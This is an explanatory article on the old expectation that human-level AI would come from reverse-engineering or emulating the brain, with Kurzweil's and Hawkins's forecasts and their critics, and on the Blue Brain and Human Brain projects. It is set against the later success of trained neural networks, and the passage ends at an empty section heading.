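# The expectation that human-level AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain, and how scaling overturned it

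## Routes to human-level AI and the terms used for them

Human-level AI (also called general AI, or AGI) means a system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. For decades, many futurists and some neuroscientists expected it to come from brain research. They thought scientists would either work out the brain's algorithms and build them into a machine, called "reverse-engineering the brain", or scan a brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind, and two large projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, set out to simulate brains on supercomputers. From about 2012, networks trained on large amounts of data advanced much faster than either line of work. Their developers also found scaling laws, formulas that predict how a network's errors shrink as it grows and trains on more data. According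 to *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, in The Transmitter, many of these advances diverged from neuroscience as a source of ideas. Human-level AI now looks likely to arrive before a copied human brain. It is still unclear whether trained networks can reach human level without borrowing more from the brain, and whether a copied brain could come soon enough to matter.

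The four main routes to human-level AI differ most in what their builders have to understand beforehand. Recognising a face in a photograph illustrates this.

### Programs written by hand

In symbolic AI, a programmer represents a problem in symbols that people can read, such as logical statements or positions on a game board, and writes rules for manipulating them. This approach worked well early on for problems whose rules people already knew. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* records that Hao Wang's program proved all of the nearly 400 logic theorems in *Principia Mathematica*.

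Faces are harder because nobody knows the rules. To a computer, a photograph is a grid of brightness values. The programmer would have to specify which patterns in that grid make up an eye or a jawline, which distances between them identify a person, and how to allow for shadow, a turned head or a new beard. People recognise faces but cannot say how they do it. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who took the lead in writing the 1955 proposal for a "Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), described the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) wrote that people perform many tasks for which researchers had no clear idea of a mechanism, and gave locating people as his example. The hand-written route requires a complete and explicit theory of the task, though no knowledge of the brain.

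### Designs taken from neuroscience

The brain already recognises faces, so someone building a machine to recognise them might find out how the brain does it and copy the method. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends a sharp electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and much of learning consists of those changes.

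Real neurons are more varied than this sketch suggests. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes a maggot neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the body stretches, so its firing rate indicates the amount of stretch rather than a simple yes or no.

Building a face recogniser from neuroscience would require knowing what each stage of the visual system computes from the stage before it, and how the connections came to be right. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel supplied part of the answer when they probed the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details, from lines up to whole images. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024),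 the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo recalls that decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between areas of the monkey's visual system without explaining how those areas processed their inputs. His group made more progress from about 2013, when it took the outline of its models from the anatomy and used AI engineering tools to set the unknown values so that the models succeeded at recognising objects.

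Neuromorphic AI borrows much of its working from the brain without copying any particular person. (Neuromorphic hardware, by contrast, means chips built from neuron-like circuits.) *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that an AI built on only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

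### Emulation of a particular brain

Whole brain emulation, "emulation" for short, is a model of an entire brain that behaves as the original does because it reproduces the same causal structure. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, rest the idea on the hypothesis that emulating a brain requires only a database of the necessary low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its parts change state from moment to moment. They distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. If a team had only the first kind of knowledge but made a good enough copy, the copy would recognise the faces the original person knew, though the team might not understand how.

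Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, break the work into three steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living animal.
2. After its death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, and trace every neuron and synapse through the stack.
3. They build a computer model on that wiring, adjust it until it reproduces the recordings, and test it by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body.

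The recordings matter because wiring alone leaves open how strongly and in what pattern each cell responds.

The second step produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists have complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A human brain holds about 86 billion neurons by the count of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who set out to check the older figure of 100 billion in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). Common estimates of the number of synapses range from 10^14, the figure given by Quanta Magazine, to 10^15, or between about one thousand and twelve thousand per neuron on average.

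Emulation requires a theory of the brain's parts instead of a theory of the task, and nobody has a complete version of either. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful copy needs. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or the model may also need to include the glial cells that surround neurons and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. A partial brain emulation, a working model of some parts or functions of a brain, would omit much of this detail.

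### Simulation and emulation

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, which causes much confusion about how close anyone has come to copying a brain. A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some measured activity of brain tissue, at any level of detail. An emulation must produce its results the same way the original does. The word comes from computing, where an emulator runs software made for another machine by reproducing that machine's low-level functions.

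Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. The model simulates the system if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

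No model of a brain could be expected to meet the definition if it were applied strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which the smallest initial difference grows until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. Brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would, for practical purposes, follow one of the courses the original might have taken. They also distinguish a "mind emulation", which is detailed and correct enough to produce the effects of a mind, from a "person emulation", which reproduces a particular mind.

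In an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, a language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a model can match every page and still be wrong about the person. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons, and they add that an emulation can meet their minimum conditions and still be inaccurate.

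### Networks trained on data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and sends the output to units in the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. They usually start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

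Training by gradient descent changes them a little at a time. Take the smallest possible case, a network with a single weight of 0.5 that multiplies its input by that weight. Given the input 2, it outputs 1. If the right answer was 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, here 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that the error falls as the weight rises. The rule is to move the weight against the slope by a small step:

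new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the output from 1 to 1.8, and the squared error from 4 to 1.44. Training a large network repeats this step over a huge number of examples, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers.

To build a system that recognises faces, a programmer needs photographs labelled with the right names, a way to measure error, a network of suitable shape and enough computing power, but not an account of how people recognise faces. Image systems usually use convolutional networks, which borrow a simplified version of the layered scheme that Hubel and Wiesel found. Their early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and later ones larger patterns such as ears or whole faces, without a programmer writing a detector for each.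 Language models are trained the same way, except that the right answer is the next piece of a text instead of a name. Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and electrical engineering, told the National Academies workshop that building powerful AI models no longer takes insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He added that AI researchers remain curious about how brains learn from so few examples.

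That processing power is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The compute used to train a model is measured in total FLOP. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse-sized brain model with simplified neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, a computer would perform about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP in a day.

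### Machines that need not imitate brains

Symbolic researchers mostly rejected the expectation that brain research would lead the way. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that AI "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable." Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further and held that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. If they were right, the brain is one of many possible symbol-manipulating machines, and general intelligence does not depend on being built from brain cells.

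Their side used aircraft as an analogy. Would-be aviators long tried to copy birds, and according to a 2019 talk abstract from Auburn University, the Wright brothers succeeded by asking about lift and stability instead of flapping and feathers. The comparison shows that a machine can do what an animal does by other means. It does not show which means will work first, or whether some feature of the bird is worth copying after all. It also fits symbolic AI better than it fits the networks that eventually outperformed it. Aircraft builders had wind tunnels and a growing theory of aerodynamics, and symbolic researchers hoped for a comparable theory of reasoning, but the makers of trained networks got results without such a theory of intelligence.

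By the early 2010s, opinion on emulation had split sharply by community. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did. The groups gave similar answers about the other approaches. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain, so the result does not show whether the cited authors saw any use in borrowing ideas from one.

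### Turning points, 1943 to 2026

- **1943:** Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts model the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off.
- **1956:** The Dartmouth workshop launches artificial intelligence as a field.
- **1958:** The US Navy unveils Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network that learns by adjusting its weights.
- **1986:** Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularise backpropagation, and biologists publish the wiring of *C. elegans*.
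- **2005:** The Blue Brain Project begins in Switzerland.
- **2008:** Sandberg and Bostrom publish their roadmap to whole brain emulation.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a convolutional network, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- **2013:** The European Union's Human Brain Project begins.
- **2017:** Google researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind most later language models.
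- **2020:** OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2024:** Researchers publish the connectome of a whole adult fruit-fly brain.
- **2026:** The strongest general-purpose AI systems are all trained networks, and none is a copy of a brain.

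## The forecast that understanding the brain would come first

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave the best-known argument that human-level AI would follow from brain research. Kurzweil, who had worked on pattern recognition, including speech recognition, for about forty years, thought most AI researchers had ignored the brain because nobody had tools precise enough to show how it worked. He expected those tools to improve so fast that scientists would understand every region of the brain within about two decades, and he expected human-level machines around 2029.

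### From brain scans to human-level machines

Kurzweil's argument started from his claim that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that databases of brain scans and models were growing about as fast. At that rate, a quantity grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. When colleagues told him that a detailed understanding of the brain was a century or more away, he replied that they were assuming progress would continue at its current pace. By the 2020s he expected billions of "nanobots", robots designed at the scale of molecules, to travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from inside.

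Researchers would then turn the data into working models, one region at a time. Kurzweil counted several hundred regions and said researchers had modeled a couple of dozen. One of his main examples was Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, which followed sound along five parallel pathways and could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil disclosed in an endnote that he advised Watts's company. The modeled regions were unrepresentative of the rest, because by Kurzweil's own account researchers least understood the cerebral cortex, which handles most perception, planning and decision-making.

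Kurzweil expected scientists to extract principles from the models. He thought they could do this without reproducing every cell, because a system is often simpler to describe at a higher level. The equations for a single transistor are complex, yet a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He argued that a brain region that detects faces should likewise be easier to describe than the chemistry of its neurons. This reliance on principles distinguishes his forecast from whole brain emulation, which could succeed without anyone understanding them. He discussed copying individual people as a separate and more controversial application.

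Engineers would also need computers powerful enough to run the models, and Kurzweil thought these would be ready first. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. He called this "necessary but not sufficient", since engineers would still need the software. He expected detailed models of every brain region by the late 2020s, and engineers would then apply the principles to the computers of the day. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He had already made a $20,000 bet on that date with Mitch Kapor, with the proceeds going to charity.

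In an interview that Econlib (2005) quoted, Kurzweil again predicted that a full understanding of the brain's methods would come before machines that match human intelligence. He described a toolkit that would combine methods taken directly from the brain, methods loosely inspired by it, and methods from decades of ordinary AI research. He also expected future AIs to educate themselves on the human knowledge accumulating online. But he called reverse-engineering the brain the "specific game plan" for human-level intelligence, and he relied on it when critics asked where the software would come from.

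### The genome argument

One of those critics, the zoologist Thomas Ray, put the brain's complexity at the equivalent of billions of lines of code. Kurzweil thought this far too high, because the instructions for growing a brain have to fit into the genome and the cell machinery that reads it. The Wired reporter Priya Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, set out his arithmetic in 2010:

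1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole comes to 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
2. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes per line, 25 million bytes make a million lines of code.

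Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, told Ganapati that he agreed a million lines might be enough.

The result does not depend much on the exact inputs. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil put the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, and the brain's share at slightly more than half in one chapter and perhaps two thirds in another. Those figures give a design of about 15 to 67 million bytes, or 0.6 to 2.7 million lines at the same 25 bytes per line. Software engineers already handled larger programs, and he cited the code for the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, which ran to tens of millions of lines.

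Kurzweil estimated that an adult brain contains far more information than this, thousands of trillions of bytes. He attributed the difference to repetition, chance and learning. In the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, a few genes specify a basic pattern of four cell types, and the growing brain repeats that pattern billions of times with random variation. Experience then shapes the connections. A million lines of code would therefore describe something like a newborn learner, and Kurzweil told Ganapati that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it.

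The argument is weakest where it infers that a design with a short description will be discovered early. Kurzweil compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed figure that a computer draws by repeating one short formula, z → z² + c. But a person who had only the picture might take a very long time to find the formula. If the genome argument is right, it limits how much design there is to find, but it gives no estimate of how long the search will take.

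### Hawkins and the single cortical algorithm

Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, that if the brain repeats a few patterns, scientists might need to decode only one of them. He built on a 1978 proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The human cortex has six layers of cells and looks much the same everywhere, whether it handles sight, touch or language. Mountcastle inferred that every part of it performs the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of the signals it receives. Experiments on newborn ferrets supported him. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part came to respond to sight.

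Hawkins proposed that the common operation is prediction from memory. In his account, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly uses them to predict the next sensory input. If someone moved the knob on your front door by an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you had not been thinking about the knob, because your brain did not predict what your hand felt. The cortex makes these predictions at many levels at once, from edges and sounds up to sentences and plans. When a lower level fails to predict its input, it passes the unexpected input to higher levels.

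Hawkins expected engineers to build an intelligent machine by finding the cortical algorithm, writing it in software, connecting it to sensors and letting it learn. He insisted more firmly than Kurzweil that understanding the brain had to come first, because he doubted that either conventional AI or the neural networks of the time would lead to real intelligence without a theory of the brain. His approach would take less work than Kurzweil's, since it needed one discovery rather than several hundred regional models, but it depended more on a single inference, from similar anatomy to a common algorithm. Similar anatomy makes a common algorithm plausible but doesn't reveal what it is, and many different learning rules could run on the same six layers.

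### How widely researchers shared the expectation

Some neuroscientists were as optimistic as the futurists. Kurzweil opened his chapter on the brain with Watts's judgement that a "meaningful understanding of brain function" was possible within two decades. He placed it beside a passage by J. G. Taylor, B. Horwitz and K. J. Friston, who thought new imaging should allow researchers to discover the brain's overall programs. He chose these quotations to support his case, and others in the field expected to wait a century.

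The survey of research approaches that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 gives a broader picture. About 170 people answered, and across all groups the shares for the approaches that matter here (with several choices allowed) were:

| Research approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
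| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |

Algorithms from the brain were a leading candidate, though fewer than half of the respondents chose them. Neural networks and large datasets, which together produced most of the later progress, came close behind. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, as 72 respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence. Respondents who chose computational neuroscience did not necessarily believe, as Hawkins did, that AI had to wait for it.

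### Whether the genome limits the brain's complexity

Ganapati's article, which reported that reverse-engineering the brain might be a decade away, drew an angry reply from the biologist PZ Myers, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil answered in an open letter that he had said two decades, and that he meant only the brain's basic principles of operation. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the timescale had never been his point. He objected that Kurzweil had given no reason for any date except a general appeal to exponential growth.

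The more serious dispute was about the genome. Myers argued that the brain results from proteins interacting in complex ways as the embryo develops. The genome supplies those proteins, he said, but does not contain the brain's design the way a file contains a program. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to read the brain's design out of the genome, and that researchers would have to study the brain itself. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain can hold "prior to the brain’s interaction with its environment."

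The neurologist Steven Novella, reviewing the exchange in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), thought this reply was wrong about development, because there is no brain before interaction with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs use against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Each kind of input adds information that the genome lacks.

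Novella is right about the biology, but his objection weakens Kurzweil's argument less than it seems to. Kurzweil already assumed that a brain-like machine would need training, and engineers can provide images and speech. His limit could still apply to the starting state and the learning rules. Myers's point about proteins is harder to answer. A program can be short because the machine running it does much of the processing, and the genome relies on the chemistry of living cells in the same way. In the book, Kurzweil had allowed for ribosomes, enzymes and the proteins that control genes, and maintained that they did not change the order of magnitude. Even so, an engineer using the genome's compact description would have to compute the effects of the cell's chemistry.

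Kurzweil's letter also relied on repetition in the cortex, describing a module that recurs about a billion times. Novella agreed that such modules exist, but denied that anyone could describe the cortex by describing one module and adding "repeat". Each copy connects to other regions and to the body in its own way, and those connections may hold much of what matters. He thought the early visual areas, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field, were the easiest part of the brain to decode, but nobody knew how a pattern of connections stores a word together with its sound, spelling and meaning. This objection applies to Hawkins too, because a scientist who found the common algorithm would still have to work out how the regions fit together.

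### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a large brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the growth rate itself. In their 2011 Technology Review essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they described a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it, so their understanding grows more slowly even as their instruments improve.

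Novella had made much the same point a year earlier, with illustrative numbers. If each 1% improvement is ten times harder than the one before, and tools double in power every year, each further percentage point takes about 3.3 years, the time tools need to become ten times as powerful. Exponential growth in tools then produces only steady progress, and a hundred such steps would take more than three centuries. Novella thought that understanding the brain gets harder in this way, whereas the last tenth of the human genome was no harder to sequence than the first. He also thought that nobody knew how many layers of complexity remained.

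Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves in the same magazine. He said that they had mistaken the complexity of the brain's wiring for the complexity of its design, and he repeated the arguments from the genome and from repetition in the cortex. This answers a claim about how much there is to discover, but not one about how hard each discovery is. His critics had the better argument here, because Kurzweil had growth curves for scanners and computers but none for understanding. The NESS criticised him for never quantifying how much of the brain scientists understood.

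They were less successful on AI. Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, which in 2010 had stopped improving as fast as Kurzweil predicted. Within a few years, deep networks trained on large collections of recorded speech cut error rates sharply, without anyone first solving the neuroscience of hearing. Allen and Greaves believed that software with human-level abilities required a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They shared that premise with Kurzweil and Hawkins, and disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about how long the understanding would take.

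### Separating the date from the route

Kurzweil forecast both a date for human-level AI and a route to it. The date, 2029, is still in the future. Present systems do not show whether it will prove right, since they do well on many tasks but do not cover the full range of human intellectual work.

Scientists still do not have the detailed models of all the brain's regions that Kurzweil expected, and no nanobots scan brains from the inside. Developers did not need either to build the AI systems that have come closest to human-level ability. Kurzweil was wrong that the design would come from the brain, but he was right about some features of the software. He expected it to learn for itself from a compact design and to draw on the text available online, which is a fair outline of how developers now train language models.

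In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil credits "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data" with AI breakthroughs that came sooner than even experts expected. That sentence, from his introduction, does not mention models of brain regions. He still lists a better understanding of human biology among the trends changing the world, and he concludes that events have kept to his schedule.

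Kurzweil's dates could still prove right even though he was wrong about the method, because he based them largely on the falling price of computing, and trained networks benefit from cheap computing at least as much as brain models would have. By his figures, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out. If a machine reaches human level by 2029, that will support his extrapolation of computing power, but it will not show that engineers had to understand the brain first.

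## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Kurzweil and Hawkins expected scientists to find the brain's principles first and engineers to build on them. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted instead to build a detailed model of brain tissue first and then use it to find out how the brain works. He founded two projects to do this. The Swiss government funded Blue Brain from 2005 to 2024, and the European Union backed the much larger Human Brain Project from 2013 to 2023. Neither simulated a whole human brain in cellular detail. Because the projects had not forecast human-level AI, this failure is direct evidence against the promise of brain simulation but only indirect evidence against the idea that AI would come from the brain.

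### Building cortex from a sample

*Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) describes Blue Brain's first supercomputer as four black boxes in a Lausanne basement that together performed 22.8 trillion operations per second. Markram called the result "the first model of the brain that has been built from the bottom-up." Bottom-up modelling starts from measured cells and synapses without specifying what the circuit is for, whereas Watts's model of hearing was built to perform a task.

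No laboratory could measure every neuron and synapse in even a small block of cortex, so Markram's group measured a sample and inferred the rest. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, applied this method to the part of the cortex that handles touch from the hind limbs in two-week-old rats. They worked in five steps:

1. They recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 took the stain well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team rebuilt 1,009 in three dimensions. It distinguished 55 shapes and 11 patterns of firing, which combined into 207 types of neuron.
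2. They counted the cells in stained tissue and placed about 31,000 model neurons in a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres, in the measured proportions. To get enough different cells, they copied the 1,009 shapes with small random variations.
3. They inferred the wiring. Neurons receive most of their signals on branches called dendrites, and in the filled volume axons touched or nearly touched dendrites at about 638 million places, far too many for all of them to be synapses. The team deleted most of these contacts, partly at random and partly by removing connections with too few contacts, until the remaining ones matched what anatomists had measured. About 37 million synapses were left.
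4. They set the electrical behaviour. A program adjusted up to 13 kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, until each type of model neuron fired like the recorded ones. Further rules determined how each synapse would respond to repeated signals.
5. They ran the model on a supercomputer and compared its activity with recordings from slices and from live animals.

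The model contained 1,941 kinds of connection, classified by the shapes of the two cells involved, and for the vast majority nobody had measured how strong the synapses were. Where measurements existed, the model cells responded too weakly. The team concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the strengths, and raised them about threefold for synapses that excite the receiving cell and twofold for those that inhibit it. It then gave each unmeasured kind of connection the average for its broad class, with random variation from synapse to synapse. For ten kinds of connection not used to set these values, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6, where 1 would be perfect.

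### What the digital tissue reproduced

Despite relying on so much inference, the model produced a realistic total number of synapses. It implied about 184 million in the volume, including those on axons arriving from outside, and the group's separate electron-microscope study of a comparable volume gave 182 million. This agreement supports the total but provides little evidence about which neurons connect to which.

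When the researchers lowered the calcium level around the simulated cells, which affects some kinds of synapse more than others, the activity switched sharply from synchronised bursts to irregular firing. New experiments on real brain slices confirmed this prediction.

Markram and colleagues then tried to replicate several published experiments on live animals without changing any of the model's parameters. In one, they simulated the flick of a whisker with a pulse through 60 input fibres. As in real rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first, although fewer simulated cells than real ones went quiet. In another, groups of three neurons fired in precisely timed sequences, as they do in live cortex. These effects appeared only near the switch between synchronised and irregular firing, so the match depended on running the model at a suitable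 calcium level.

Living cortex also alternates between active and quiet periods, known as UP and DOWN states, which the model did not reproduce. Markram and colleagues thought the cause might lie in connections with other brain regions or in chemical signals that they had not modelled. Only about 20% of the synapses in the volume came from neurons inside it. The model also had no glial cells, blood vessels or plasticity (lasting change in its synapses). A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as the model.

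### How Blue Brain ended

By the time the Blue Brain Project closed, it was aiming to model the mouse brain. Its final statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, defines success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automatically building models of the mouse brain and of parts of the rat and human brains. The project's *Press Resources* page gives a final count of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. Most regions of the mouse brain have detailed models, and less familiar ones have simplified models.

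According to the statement, these models "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain". They represent average information about neurons and their connections, so they simulate mouse brain tissue but do not emulate any particular mouse. According to the Blue Brain Project's closing page, an independent foundation took over supporting users of the algorithms in 2025, and the algorithms came to more than 18 million lines of code. That is far more than the million lines Kurzweil estimated for a brain, but the comparison is not a fair test of his estimate because the software also had to manage databases and run supercomputers.

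### Ten years away in 2009, and again in 2013

Markram had set a larger goal in a 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*: "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain." The work on rodents had been a proof of concept, and he now meant to scale it up. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, adding that if the project succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience. He estimated that simulating each neuron took a laptop's worth of computing, so a piece of cortex with 10,000 neurons needed the equivalent of 10,000 laptops. At that rate, simulating the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need the equivalent of 86 billion laptops.

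Three years later, insideHPC's *Building a Brain inside a Supercomputer* (2012) introduced a video of the talk with the remark that a full human brain simulation might be just ten years away, no closer than before. The European Union was then choosing two research projects to receive up to €1 billion each over a decade, and Markram (2012) argued for his in Scientific American, in *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. He described an instrument that "will not require that all mysteries of the brain be unraveled first." Researchers would put in what they knew, use the model to predict what they did not, and run experiments to fill the gaps. Eventually they would have "a unified working model of the brain", accurate from the whole organ down to its molecules. A summary printed with the article gave a much vaguer forecast, that by 2020 digital brains might represent anything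 from a single cell to the whole brain.

The Human Brain Project won its grant on 23 January 2013. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that the idea had many neuroscientists "in an uproar". Markram nevertheless said that the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in Nature in August 2023. His ten-year deadline, first set in 2009, had moved to 2023. In the same article, Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project, said that it might never have got its funding without some "ridiculously ambitious goal".

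### The revolt of 2014 and the change of course

The project received less money than the headline figure. Of the promised €1 billion, €607 million arrived over ten years, and Scientific American attributes €406 million of that to the EU, which leaves about €201 million from other sources. (The European Commission's later assessment describes the whole €607 million as EU funding.)

In 2014, within the project's first year, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the second round of funding, and several hundred eventually signed. They objected to both the science and the management. Markram explained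 the opposition by saying that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

The project's board set up a mediation that September. According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the 27 mediators advised the project to choose concrete long-term objectives that it could reach in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, bring cognitive neuroscience back, open part of the budget to outside groups, and describe its mission faithfully in public. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body, which ended Markram's control.

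The new leadership moved away from a single bottom-up model and combined detailed simulation with work that starts from behaviour and mental functions. It also put more effort into shared tools. In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms, which it later merged into an online infrastructure called EBRAINS. EBRAINS lets researchers consult an atlas with more than 200 maps of human brain areas, run simulations and share data. The project also opened two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside users.

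One group later built personalised models of the brains of people with epilepsy to help surgeons find where seizures begin, and tested them in a trial with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals. These models describe the average activity of whole populations of neurons, which takes far less computing than simulating every cell. The project stopped distributing funds at the end of September 2023. The Commission then granted €38 million to continue EBRAINS until 2026.

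### What the projects claimed about AI

In 2009 Markram gave three reasons for modelling the human brain: to understand ourselves, to replace some animal experiments, and to find better treatments for mental disorders. He did not mention AI. insideHPC likewise described Blue Brain's aim as mainly biomedical, but it also recalled that when Seed Magazine asked Markram what a simulation of a full brain might do, he answered, "Everything. I mean everything." His remark about the hologram, a flourish at the end of a talk, pointed the same way, since a simulated brain that gives a talk at TED would have a good claim to human-level ability. These remarks show what Markram thought a finished simulation could do, but he did not predict in them that AI would arrive by this route before any other.

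Journalists sometimes put it more strongly. Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* described Markram's dream as a supercomputer model that could learn new behaviour and develop cognitive skills. Markram's own comparison in the same article was to an observational instrument, "the Hubble telescope for the brain".

The Human Brain Project made claims about computing. The EU's research database, CORDIS, describes the brain as an energy-efficient computer that learns and repairs itself, and suggests that understanding and mimicking it might revolutionise information technology. Pipa and colleagues quote a larger ambition from the original grant proposal, "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The proposal presented this as a distant aim, and "emulate" here means reproducing the brain's abilities, not copying a particular person's brain. The plans for the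 project's ten years were more modest. Its one-page summary lists neuromorphic hardware based on brain models, and virtual robots controlled by brain models.

The two projects are part of this history, although neither fully stated the expectation that human-level AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain. They treated brain research as a source of better computers, and Markram thought a complete simulation would have the abilities of a mind. The missed 2023 deadline was for simulating a human brain, and nobody in either project had set a date for general AI.

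### Two verdicts on the Human Brain Project

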